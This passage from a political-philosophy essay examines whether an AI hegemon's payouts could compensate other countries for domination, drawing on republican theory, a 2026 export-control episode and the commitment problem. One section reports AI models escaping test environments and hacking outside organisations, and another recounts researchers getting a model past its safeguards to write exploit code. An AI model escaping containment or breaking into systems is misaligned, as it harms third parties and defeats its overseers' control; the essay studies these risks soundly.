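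Gädeke doubts that the gains would be easy to establish. Even an oppressive state may protect its citizens in some ways, for example by enforcing contracts and keeping the currency stable. Outside powers may also work with local elites and strengthen the oppressors.

She also asks who would decide that the gains outweigh the loss. If the powerful state decides for itself, it already has the unchecked power in question and is only considering whether to use it. Having a good reason to use that power doesn't make it less arbitrary.

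Her last objection is that domination is a continuing relationship, so nobody can use it selectively to get a result, as they might use a single act of interference. Outsiders can sometimes justify interfering with an oppressive government, but only under institutions that bind both sides, and outsiders who act through such institutions do not dominate anyone.

Gädeke wants every state to belong to common institutions, which could then authorise action against an oppressive member. Pettit comes close to this position in his 2016 article, where he allows intervention only under widely recognised standards and wants states to provide aid and relief jointly. Neither would let a hegemon appoint itself guardian of another country's people.

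Her question about who decides is stronger than her doubts about the gains, which depend on the facts of each case. But it shows only that a gain in freedom would not make the hegemon's position legitimate, and people might still gain. If a dictator stops jailing his critics because the hegemon told him to, the critics have much less to fear from him, even though their safety now depends on the hegemon not changing its mind.

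### Domination that nobody intends

The philosopher Mark Rigstad thinks that Pettit exaggerates how separate peoples are and relies too much on self-sufficient states to secure freedom at home. Pettit also recognises domination only where identifiable agents impose it, whether on purpose or through negligence. Rigstad argues that this leaves Pettit's theory poorly equipped to deal with domination that comes from the structure of the global order.

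Amy Allen makes a related criticism, summarised in the introduction to *Domination and Global Political Justice* (Buckinx, Trejo-Mathys and Waligore, 2015). She counts as power both the ability to interfere and the ways in which institutions set the agenda and people's interests and sense of who they are take shape. She adds that many people's actions can combine to oppress others even when none of them intends any harm. Pettit holds that only agents can dominate, but that some structures make it easier for them to do so, and that fighting domination will often mean changing those structures first.

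Suppose a hegemon gives AI services to another country out of goodwill. Local software firms and technical colleges close because they can't compete. Ten years later nobody in the country can run its hospitals without the hegemon's systems, although nobody planned this or threatened anyone. Pettit can object that the country is now in the hegemon's power, and his view gives a reason to protect the colleges before they close. Rigstad and Allen could object even if the services came from dozens of rival firms, none of which could cut the country off.

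Their criticism therefore does little to weaken the complaint against a single hegemon, which is an identifiable agent whatever its intentions. It matters more if poor countries depend on a foreign AI industry that no one company controls.

### Who gets paid

A dominating giver can still give a fair share, as Buckinx and colleagues observe, so the size of a payout doesn't show whether its recipients are free. Suppose a hegemon spends 50 billion dollars a year on a country of ten million people. That is 5,000 dollars each, but the people's freedom partly depends on who receives the money and whether those recipients can control their own government.

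**The hegemon pays a government that answers to its citizens.** Pettit's theory fits this case best. The hegemon dominates the citizens mainly as a people. It can cut them all off, but it can't easily single out a critic, because it pays one sum to a treasury that decides who gets what. It could demand that the government punish her, but she would still have courts and voters to appeal to. The citizens might be able to look any foreigner in the eye even if their ministers failed the straight-talk test, but they control those ministers only as far as the hegemon's wishes allow.

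**The hegemon pays a government that does not answer to its citizens.** If a general runs the country, the citizens are at his mercy, and he is at the mercy of the hegemon. The payout may also strengthen his hold on power, because a ruler who receives 50 billion dollars from abroad needs less tax from his subjects and has less reason to listen to them. If the hegemon could refuse to pay whoever overthrew him, the citizens would be in much the same position as Gädeke's rebels. In Gädeke's view, they have a complaint against both powers, and removing the general would resolve only the complaint against him.

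**The government answers to its citizens, and the hegemon pays them directly.** The hegemon now has an account for each person and can close one without affecting the others. Gädeke calls power over individuals in other countries transnational domination, and power over states international domination. A journalist who criticised the hegemon would risk her own 5,000 dollars. Her government could replace the money but couldn't make the hegemon resume the payments. Halldenius (2010) argues in *Building Blocks of a Republican Cosmopolitanism* that satisfying someone's interest does not satisfy a right if it depends on goodwill and could end at any time. She adds that national borders may be irrelevant to the powers that make people vulnerable.

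Parliament may still depend on the hegemon when payments go directly to citizens instead of into the state budget, because voters who receive the payments may turn against a government that offends the hegemon. The citizens could then be unfree collectively as well as individually.

**The government does not answer to its citizens, and the hegemon pays them directly.** The case for direct payment is strongest here. A woman who needed a state job to eat now has an income from the hegemon, so she depends less on the general and can refuse to inform on her neighbours.

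Whether she is freer overall depends on what each of them can do to her. If she could live on either income alone, she is less dependent with two providers than with one. If either of them can ruin her, perhaps because the general controls the banks that handle the payments, she has to stay on good terms with both. The hegemon may also need the general's permission to pay anyone in his country, and the general could ask for something in return.

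The compensatory argument looks most plausible in this case. Since domination comes in degrees, the woman may be less dominated than she was before the payments began. Gädeke could accept this and still deny that the hegemon may cite her gains as a reason to hold unchecked power over her.

### The hegemon's own citizens

People inside the hegemon's borders may be no safer from domination than people outside. Unless they can remove those who run the AI and overrule their decisions, they are in the same position as the subjects of a benevolent despot, whom Pettit considers dominated. If they do have that control, they share in the hegemon's power, and foreigners live at the mercy of an electorate they don't belong to.

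The citizens of a country with a dominant AI could lose control of that AI without a coup. A private company might grow so powerful that its own government could no longer regulate it, or a few officials might run a state's AI in secret. Elections might continue, but on Pettit's view they would make the citizens free only if the results could change what the people running the AI did.

Buckinx and colleagues note that republics have often cared about freedom at home while dominating others abroad, and that some republicans feared empire would corrupt liberty at home. They report the political theorist John McCormick's reading that even Machiavelli, whom many remember as a champion of conquest, put liberty ahead of glory when the two conflicted. The danger to liberty at home is fairly concrete in the case of AI, because a system that lets officials stop payments to any person abroad would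 probably work just as well on their own citizens.

If the hegemon came to govern the whole world, as Forethought thinks the first project to build AGI might, there would be no outsiders. On Pettit's definition, everyone whom it ruled and in whose name it claimed to act would belong to a single people. Pettit leaves open whether republican freedom might do better under a world state. But the recipients of payouts could no longer complain that a foreign power controlled their government. They would instead have the older complaint that their ruler was unchecked, as would the hegemon's original citizens.

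## Would an AI hegemon hold that kind of power?

An AI hegemon is by definition a power that no one else can check, so it might also dominate everyone else by definition, but whether a lead in AI could put anyone in that position is a separate question. A company might be years ahead of its rivals and still need its government's permission, other firms' chips and its customers' money. Its lead amounts to domination only if the company can interfere in choices that matter to other people, and they have no adequate check on it and no tolerable way to do without it.

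### Force

The United States could already defeat most countries in a war. Other nuclear powers restrain it, and so do the allies it wants to keep, the cost of occupying territory, and soldiers and voters who may refuse to go along. Pettit could say that these restraints still leave weak countries partly dominated. An AI hegemon would be a more serious case because its technology might remove those restraints.

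Occupying a hostile city takes thousands of people, some of whom may disobey an order to shoot, while autonomous weapons might carry it out. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects some of the other's missiles to survive a first strike, and an AI that could track every submarine would undermine that expectation. If an AI project went on to disarm every other military, as Forethought speculates, nobody could resist it.

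Foreigners would then meet Lovett's dependency condition even if they received nothing from the hegemon, because no country can move out of its range. The hegemon could interfere in almost any choice, and only its own laws, politics and conscience would restrain it. Its power would be less arbitrary on the rules account if its courts reliably enforced a public ban on attacking other countries, but it is hard to see how a court would enforce that ban against a government with an army of machines.

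The evidence about cyberattacks is more concrete. In early April 2026 the American company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The project was meant to let defenders repair their systems before attackers found the flaws. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the start of June. The company estimated that a major attack on the code of most partners could affect more than 100 million people.

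Anyone with sole access to such a tool could find the flaws in a country's power grid before its engineers did. They could also attack a single ministry or newspaper at little cost, and investigators might never trace the attack to them. A monopoly on such tools would therefore matter even if its holder never deployed troops.

Whoever hands out the tool also decides which countries' hospitals stay exposed to other attackers. Withholding it from a country would not normally count as interference. But suppose the hegemon offered it only to governments that voted with it at the United Nations. A government that expected to be attacked while it lacked the tool could hardly say no, so on Pettit's view the offer would reduce that government's freedom.

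### Services that other economies run on

A hegemon could also coerce a country without attacking it, by withdrawing the AI that its hospitals, tax offices and factories use. How much power this gives the hegemon depends on how long the country could cope without the AI and how long a replacement would take. A country that can manage for two weeks but needs eighteen months to switch suppliers has no realistic way to leave. If it had kept trained staff and an older system on standby, carrying out the same threat might cause only a month of disruption. The same supplier can therefore dominate one government much more than another.

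If a company provides the AI and its home government can order it to stop, foreign customers are exposed to both the company and that government. Several American allies were in this position in June 2026.

### The suspension of June 2026

European institutions spent that spring trying to get access to Mythos. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to be given access. Anthropic offered it to ENISA late that month, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). On 2 June the company announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations, from more than 15 countries, to Project Glasswing once they met its security requirements.

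ENISA did not yet have the model and was still waiting for confirmation, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, dates ENISA's access to Mythos 5 to 2 June, but Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 until a week later.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. It made Claude Fable 5 available to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few Glasswing partners.

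Three days later, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The ban extended to foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept running.

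Lutnick did not explain what had alarmed him. Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that day, complaining that it had received no specific details and calling the order a misunderstanding. It gave a fuller explanation on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to find software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this finding, and the reason for the order remains disputed.

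European governments could do little while the models were down. Their leaders met Donald Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in France but did not discuss the order, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI. By 25 June the EU was in talks with the White House. According to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), it had to negotiate with "the government that can switch it off" rather than with the company that made the model.

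On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners, which Anthropic described as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about Mythos 5 for its international partners. ENISA did not get Mythos 5 until September, and it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

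The most important fact for the question of domination is that a single official could end foreigners' access to the models within hours. On the control account, his power was clearly arbitrary, because the foreigners who lost access had no say in the decision. It was also arbitrary on the interest account. Lutnick said his department had assessed "diversion risks", meaning the danger that the models would reach hostile users, but nothing forced it to weigh how the suspension would harm Europe. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing the models stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies.

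The rules account is the most favourable to Washington, since Lutnick acted under published statutes and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada was able to sue. But outsiders could hardly have foreseen how he used those statutes. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the American law firm Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had long held that using software over the internet is not an export, and advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 supported this view. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. The firm knew of no precedent for using these legal grounds to demand a licence for every foreigner regardless of country.

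The government also kept the order private. In the days after it was issued, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that officials had not published its text, the reason for it, or its legal basis. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global 2026). The secrecy counts against Washington even on Lovett's account, because the people affected did not know which rule applied to them until it had already cut off their access.

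Americans had more ways to object than foreigners did. Legislators questioned Lutnick in a letter dated 18 June, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), and could question Kessler in person. Europeans could lobby, but they relied largely on an American company's talks with the US government.

The case is still far from a hegemon cutting off payouts. Nobody lost an income, and users had Fable 5 for only three days, so no one could yet have built a hospital system around it. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, points out that Europe lost Anthropic's two most capable models but kept the rest of the service. For that reason, the IAPP resists calling the order a "kill switch". A government may also have good reasons to stop hackers from misusing a model, and the republican complaint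 doesn't depend on Lutnick's reasons having been bad.

Lutnick reversed the order after 18 days, but that doesn't show that anyone could have forced him to. Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and had promised the government early access to future models. When Lutnick announced the withdrawal, he attributed it to his department's evaluation of the risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The official who imposed the restriction also decided when to end it. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called Washington's approach volatile, which is a practical worry for anyone planning to depend on these models. Republican theorists would worry about the power even if Washington used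 it predictably.

### Leverage after the race

The United States was not a hegemon in June 2026, and it still had reasons to keep its allies content. It wanted their markets, military bases and minerals, and their help against China. Most weak countries get some protection because the strong country needs something from them.

Advanced AI could reduce a hegemon's need for other countries' workers, markets and soldiers. A country whose workers make parts for a stronger one can threaten to stop making them, but the threat is empty if machines in the stronger country can make the parts more cheaply. The weaker country's market also matters less to a hegemon whose own economy is growing very fast, and its soldiers matter less to one that fights with drones. If this happened, countries would receive payouts just as they were losing the means to punish a broken promise.

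A middle power, an influential country with no chance of winning the AI race, may respond by allying early with the likely winner. Some forecasters call this strategy the "Vassal's Wager". They model a race without international coordination and assume that access to AI overwhelmingly determines who prevails. They also assume that once AI has automated most of the hard parts of AI research, the best AI will produce the fastest improvements, so the leader's advantage can only grow.

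On these assumptions the race has three possible outcomes. One superpower gains a decisive advantage, or humans lose control of the AI, or a superpower that is falling behind attacks its rival's research programme and starts a major war. The wager succeeds only in the first case, and only if the ally has backed the winner. Suppose the ally gives its superpower a 60 per cent chance of finishing first, an 80 per cent chance of keeping control of its AI if it does, and a 75 per cent chance of avoiding a major war. If each estimate assumes that the earlier conditions hold, the wager has a 36 per cent chance of success.

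Even then, the forecasters argue, the country gives up its autonomy and would have no recourse against anything its patron did, including violating its territory. In the success they describe, the ally is much like the slave with the kind master, since it has picked a patron that is likely to treat it well but that it has no power over afterwards.

Declining the wager would not save the country's autonomy either if one superpower wins anyway. An ally may at least have some influence on who wins and what the winner is like, and a government responsible for its citizens' safety could reasonably care a great deal about that. The forecasters mainly argue that no choice of patron keeps a middle power independent, so it has more to gain from preventing the race. But they also think that middle powers acting alone are largely unable to make the superpowers stop.

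The conclusion depends on the assumption that the lead keeps growing. AI research also needs chips, electricity and experiments that take time, and rivals can copy or steal ideas. The forecasters say outcomes are much harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can automate AI research. In that case, a middle power might keep some leverage for decades.

### Open models, rivals and chokepoints

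If other countries can keep good alternatives, no state or company will become a full hegemon. Evidence on whether they can is mainly useful for estimating how likely hegemony is. It also matters when a leader falls short of hegemony, because each alternative makes other countries less dependent on that leader.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded. According to RUSI, open models have sharply narrowed the gap with closed ones, and some are approaching the leading systems on tests of cyber skill. Closed models are still better at the hardest kinds of hacking. People often say open models lag by months, though RUSI notes that others dispute the data behind this. Singapore has built its national AI programme on Qwen, a family of open models from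 the Chinese company Alibaba, and there are regional models for Latin America, Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

A lag of a few months is tolerable only while progress is fairly slow. If the leader's capability doubles every year, a country six months behind has about 71 per cent of it. If capability doubles every month, that country has one sixty-fourth. An open model could still run the country's tax system as well as before, so it would remain a good way to avoid depending on others for ordinary services, but it would be a poor defence against an attacker 64 times as capable.

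Rival suppliers are a second way to escape this kind of power. ENISA waited more than three months for Mythos 5 after Anthropic's offer, but it had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. A customer with several good suppliers is like a worker who could easily find another job.

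But OpenAI and Anthropic are both subject to the US government. On the day Lutnick let some American organisations regain access to Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Using two American suppliers protects a European agency from the whims of either company, but much less from the US government. Adding a Chinese supplier would make it harder for either the US or Chinese government to cut the agency off, at least while the two are rivals, but it would also expose the agency to pressure from both.

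Other countries also control some of what a leader needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. The Netherlands and Taiwan could slow a leader down by refusing to supply it. This leverage would weaken over time, because an embargo would not disable chips already in data centres and the leader would have strong reason to use its AI to develop replacements. ASML's machines also contain American parts, which gives Washington some say in where ASML sells them.

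These chokepoints mainly protect the countries that hold them. A country with no role in making chips benefits from Dutch leverage only if the Dutch are willing to use it on that country's behalf. It would then depend on Dutch goodwill as well as the hegemon's.

Countries could also build their own AI. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want mid-sized economies to pool computing power, energy, talent and data in a partnership that trains its own leading models and gives members a say in the training. New techniques allow data centres in different countries to work on the same training run, though nobody has yet shown that the latest of these work at the scale of the largest models. Europe has about a tenth of the United States' computing power for AI, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey expect a large gap to remain until at least 2030. A partnership's models might therefore fall short of the leader's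 but still be good enough for members to survive a cut-off, which on the republican view would already reduce domination considerably.

All of these exits are more useful before one AI power becomes dominant. If research speeds up as the forecasters assume, open models fall further behind, the leader needs fewer imports, and a partnership has less time to catch up. If progress stays gradual, a dominant AI power may never arise, and the republican objection would apply less strongly to a leader that other countries could do without, though with some loss.

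### Could the AI itself be the master?

A hegemon holds all this power only as long as it controls its AI. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey recount that in July 2026, models OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then found three cases in which its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests. These incidents involved badly sealed test environments and fall far short of an AI that nobody could overrule, but they show that builders cannot assume they control their AI.

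In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) uses Pettit's definition of domination to argue that an AI far more intelligent than people would dominate them even if it were kind, which is what researchers who worry about losing control often aim for. The AI could interfere in anything people did, and nothing would force it to consider their interests. Sparrow starts from a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that, if we are lucky, computers might "decide to keep us as pets". A pet may be free to roam the house, but only as long as its owner allows it.

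One of three replies Sparrow considers is that a friendly AI would interfere only when this was good for us. He answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can contest its decisions.

The second reply is that the AI might ask people what they want and then do it, like a civil service that makes no policy. Sparrow sees some merit in this. But citizens are free under a government partly because they could overthrow it if it stopped listening. People who worry about superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power, so it would listen only as long as it chose to.

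The third reply is that designers might build an AI that never wants to harm people. Sparrow argues that people would still be unfree if such an AI could act against them, and he doubts that anyone could make a superintelligence unable to do so. Permanently fixing its motives would also be dangerous if its idea of people's interests turned out to be slightly wrong. He concludes that the risk of superintelligence gives people who care about freedom a strong reason to halt the research that might lead to it.

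Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that if Sparrow is right that we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist, we should not want God to exist either. An all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God could also interfere in our choices, and we could not control him, overthrow him or meet him as equals. Anyone who would welcome such a God, including an atheist who wishes there were one, must therefore reject some step in Sparrow's argument.

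Luck rejects the claim that we should want to be completely free. He describes a future in which people have grown rich and decadent with the help of a friendly AI and decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might one day threaten them. In one version, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the AI dominates humanity.

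He concludes that we should want to be optimally free, meaning as free as we can be while somebody is still able to stop us for the right reasons. On this view, being dominated is objectionable only when we are "wrongly dominated". He gives the example of parents, who need some unchecked power over their children to care for them properly.

A republican can accept Luck's judgement about the two futures. Republicans already want states to stop people from killing each other, as long as the people subject to a state can check its power. The example shows that humanity alone should not be able to veto what the AI does, because aliens have interests too, but it doesn't show that the AI should answer to nobody. The comparison with parents has a similar weakness. Children grow up, courts can remove them from abusive parents, and Luck himself says that adults are not vulnerable in the way children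 are.

Luck's defence also works only if the master interferes for the right reasons, and people ruled by a superintelligence might have no way of knowing whether theirs did. Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would. Sparrow allows that people might in some circumstances do well to agree to become an AI's pets. Both think that a friendly AI would reduce human freedom, so they disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Luck thinks the loss might be worth accepting, while Sparrow thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular to justify it.

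A human hegemon that used Luck's argument to claim it dominates others rightly would have a much weaker case. Luck's God is good by definition, while governments and companies have their own interests and have often been wrong about what was good for the people they ruled.

Sparrow's argument also complicates Simpson's suggestion that machines might one day protect people without anyone's permission. Even if the hegemon could not reprogram the machine that made the payouts, the machine might have aims of its own, and the recipients would then be at its mercy. A machine that had no aims and that nobody could alter would not dominate them. But if prices doubled, it would keep paying the old amount, and nobody could correct it.

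## Why might money fail to make up for dependence?

Suppose the race ends with an AI hegemon, that people rather than machines control it, and that it sends generous payouts to everyone else. Republicans would still object. Their argument is easier to judge when it is broken into steps:

1. An AI hegemon could interfere at will in choices that matter to other people, such as what they say, where they live and what laws they pass.
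2. Those people could not check the hegemon, and they would have no tolerable way to live without it.
3. Anyone who holds such power over people dominates them, however kindly they use it.
4. A payout gives its recipients money, goods or services, but it does not give them a check on the hegemon or an exit option.
5. So the hegemon would dominate the people it pays.
6. Domination wrongs people in a way that money does not make good.
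7. So a payout, however large, would not fully make up for living under a hegemon.

Steps 1 and 2 follow almost directly from the definition of a hegemon, though no real state or company may ever fit that definition. Step 3 is the central claim of republicanism. On Lovett's rules account, a powerful payer does not dominate the people it pays if someone else can hold it to its published rules, but nobody can enforce rules against a hegemon.

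Step 4 is weaker than it looks, because money can buy power. A country could save its payouts for ten years and then build its own data centres. The step holds only if recipients spend the money on ordinary consumption, or if the hegemon refuses to sell them what they need to become independent. For example, a hegemon that controlled the supply of chips could pay a country a trillion dollars but refuse to sell it advanced chips.

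Step 6 is the most disputed. Someone can gain from an arrangement overall and still have a legitimate complaint about it. The argument doesn't show that people would be better off poor and independent than rich and dominated, which is a stronger claim that is easy to confuse with step 6.

None of the steps involves the risk that the payments will stop. Even people who cared only about money would worry about that risk, and they could put a price on it. Suppose a payout of 30 a year has a 10 per cent chance of ending for good each year after the first. A recipient would collect 300 on average, so if she cares only about the expected total, a guaranteed 15 a year for twenty years is just as good. If step 6 is right, no such sum settles the complaint about dependence.

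### Why a hegemon might stop paying

A promise is credible if the person who makes it will still have reason to keep it later. Economists call the difficulty of making such promises the commitment problem. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) use it in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to poorer people who would then tax them.

In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. The poor can mount a revolution only in some years. When revolution threatens, the elite can buy peace by taxing itself and handing out the money, but it has no reason to continue once the threat has passed. The poor know this, so they may revolt while they can. The elite can instead extend the vote, which lets the poor majority set taxes every year from then on.

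Suppose the elite can pay each poor person at most 10 a year, and a revolution would leave each poor person 6 a year better off after counting the damage. If the poor can threaten revolution in only one year out of ten, and the elite pays only in those years, each can expect about 1 a year. They will revolt unless they get the vote, which is worth 10 a year to each of them. If they can threaten revolution in eight years out of ten, each can expect about 8 a year, and the payments are enough to prevent a revolution.

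Well-organised poor people may therefore be less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Britain and France extended the vote, while Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state but stayed under the control of a narrow elite.

The historical evidence is suggestive. Riots preceded Britain's Reform Acts of 1832 and 1867, and taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927, though the First World War must explain some of that rise. Acemoglu and Robinson also quote the prime minister Earl Grey, who said the principle of his 1832 reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". But in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* (2024), the economist Martin Osborne argues that they misinterpret Grey's statements.

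Acemoglu and Robinson reject the idea that politicians extended the vote mainly to win elections, partly because the British Conservatives lost the election that followed their 1867 reform. They also doubt that Enlightenment ideals were the main cause, since those ideals had spread across Europe decades before Germany and Sweden became democracies. But they accept that changing values largely explain why British women got the vote. Elites sometimes share power without much fear of revolution, so a dominant AI power might do the same.

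Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) posted a correction under the same title, concerning the proposition on when elites extend the vote, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction. The model's exact conditions for when elites pay rather than share power therefore deserve less trust than its basic idea that a promise made under threat loses its force when the threat goes away.

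A hegemon could outgrow its promises in the same way. Suppose it has promised its former rivals 30 a year. If it broke its word in the first year, they could still retaliate by ending trade and withholding parts for its chips, which would cost it 80. That cost halves every year as the hegemon's machines replace what it used to import. The hegemon cares only about its own costs and gives future costs the same weight as present ones.

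| The hegemon's plan | Payments made | Cost of breaking its word | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break its word in year one | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Pay once and stop in year two | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Pay twice and stop in year three | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Pay three times and stop in year four | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The hegemon's cheapest plan is to pay once and stop in year two. It makes the first payment of 30 because waiting a year lowers the cost of breaking its word by 40. Waiting another year would lower that cost by only 20, less than the payment of 30, so from year two paying is no longer in its interest. Breaking its word in year two costs 40 and saves only 30 that year, but it also saves every later payment.

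Rivals who foresee this will treat a promise of 30 a year as a single payment of 30. If that isn't enough to keep them out of the race, the promise fails.

Even if the cost of breaking the promise stayed at 80, the hegemon would do best to break its word at once, because three payments already come to 90. To keep it paying, recipients would need to be able to impose a cost of more than 30 in every year it failed to pay. This is close to Acemoglu and Robinson's condition for transfers without the vote, which is a recurring threat.

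Recipients might never have such a threat. In the model, the poor always have some chance of a future revolution, and any revolution they attempt succeeds. Against a complete hegemon that chance could be zero, and the elite would then neither pay nor share power. The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote back, although Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that coups happen. A hegemon could let foreign governments vote on how it uses its AI and then ignore the result, so sharing control also faces a commitment problem unless others gain some real control over the systems.

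The example may be too pessimistic about the hegemon's motives. Thirty a year could become trivial to a hegemon whose economy was growing very fast, and its citizens might take pride in paying. If it valued keeping its word at more than 30 a year, it would keep paying without being forced. But it might not pay even a trivial sum, since most rich countries miss an aid target of less than one per cent of national income. And if it did pay out of pride or kindness, the recipients would depend on those motives lasting.

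### If the payments never stopped

Suppose a hegemon pays other countries every year without fail, and everyone has excellent reason to believe it always will. A retired teacher in one of those countries lives well on the money, doesn't worry about losing it, and doesn't flatter anyone to keep it. It is not obvious what she has left to complain about.

Even reliable payments can be wrong. A clerk might record a recipient as dead. If she had a legal right to the money, she could go to a court that the payer had to obey. Under the hegemon, she can only write a letter asking for a correction. The hegemon is kind and will probably correct the mistake, but it decides whether there was one. It also decides whether people in her region should get more money after a flood.

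She also has no say in anything else the hegemon does, such as which diseases it cures first, how much land it leaves wild, and whether it settles other planets. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a similar condition in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think humans could slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, even if nobody won an AI race. In the milder version, which they call relative disempowerment, people stay rich through investments, government redistribution or a basic income, but can no longer direct resources towards their own ends. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an enormous loss even if living standards never fall.

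A sceptic could reply that the teacher never had much influence. Her vote was one among millions, and her country may have counted for little in world affairs. That weakens the complaint, especially for people from small or badly governed countries. But she used to have the same share in decisions as her neighbours, and could join with them to change a policy. Under the hegemon, she and all her neighbours together could not change anything it cared about.

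Krook goes further in *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) and assumes that no reward can adequately compensate for a loss of autonomy, meaning the capacity to direct one's own life. He imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and makes better decisions than people do. People let it choose their work, food and partners until it is in effect their legal guardian. Krook compares them to the "happy slaves" of pro-slavery propaganda. The writer George Fitzhugh claimed that the slaves of the American South were the happiest people in the world, and defenders of slavery argued that food and shelter made up for lost freedom. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy.

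Krook's inference that people deprived of their freedom cannot be truly happy is a risky basis for the objection. Douglass argued that outsiders misread the misery of actual slaves, but this doesn't show that dependent people can't be content. The teacher seems content, and she still chooses her own friends and books. Republicans would do better to accept that she is happy and argue that the hegemon's power over her is wrong anyway.

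Even then, the teacher's complaint is much weaker than a slave's. A kind master may die, go bankrupt or change his mind, so his slave always has some reason to be afraid. If we assume the hegemon will never stop paying, the teacher has no such fear and no need to please it. She still has no right to the money and no say in the decisions that shape her world. Some people would find that degrading, though others would hardly notice it.

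No real recipient could be as certain as she is. Governments change and company directors retire, and in June 2026 a single American official cut foreigners off from two AI models within hours. So the two complaints are hard to separate in practice, because the hegemon's freedom to stop paying gives recipients a reason to worry.

### What money can replace

Whether money can make up for the wrong of domination depends partly on what counts as compensation. In *Theories of compensation* (1989), the political theorist Robert Goodin distinguishes two kinds. One restores people's means of pursuing the same ends as before. The other offers them different satisfactions, which may make them as happy as they were, though the loss remains. A farmer whose tractor is destroyed in a flood can farm again with a new one, but if the flood destroys the village where his family has lived for centuries, a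 cruise can only give him something else to enjoy.

In the version of his essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, Goodin applies the distinction to plans for a third London airport. Some residents said that no amount of money would compensate them for having to move. Goodin thinks they meant that money can't replace lost friends, not that someone who gave up a £5,000 house for £5 million would be no better off in any sense. He expects most policies to leave at least 8 per cent of the losers with this sort of grievance. In his view, the government may still be right to build the airport, but it can't claim that paying people removes their grounds for complaint.

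Whether a payout makes up for dependence depends on what a person wanted. A woman who worked only to feed her children can still feed them when a payout replaces her wages. But a payout may not help a man who wanted to run his own business on his own terms, because the hegemon's machines undercut him however much cash he has. A country that wanted to write its own laws can't buy that ability from a power that can overrule it. The money might pay for so many other pleasures that the man and the country's citizens end up happier, but they would still have lost what they wanted.

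This supports the sixth step of the argument, but only for people who valued independence for its own sake. Others may have valued it because it kept them safe and prosperous, and a reliable payout could replace those benefits. People who lived under a dictator had little collective independence to lose, although they may have hoped to win some. A legitimate complaint can also be outweighed. Goodin is a utilitarian, and he would let the airport go ahead if the balance of reasons favoured it.

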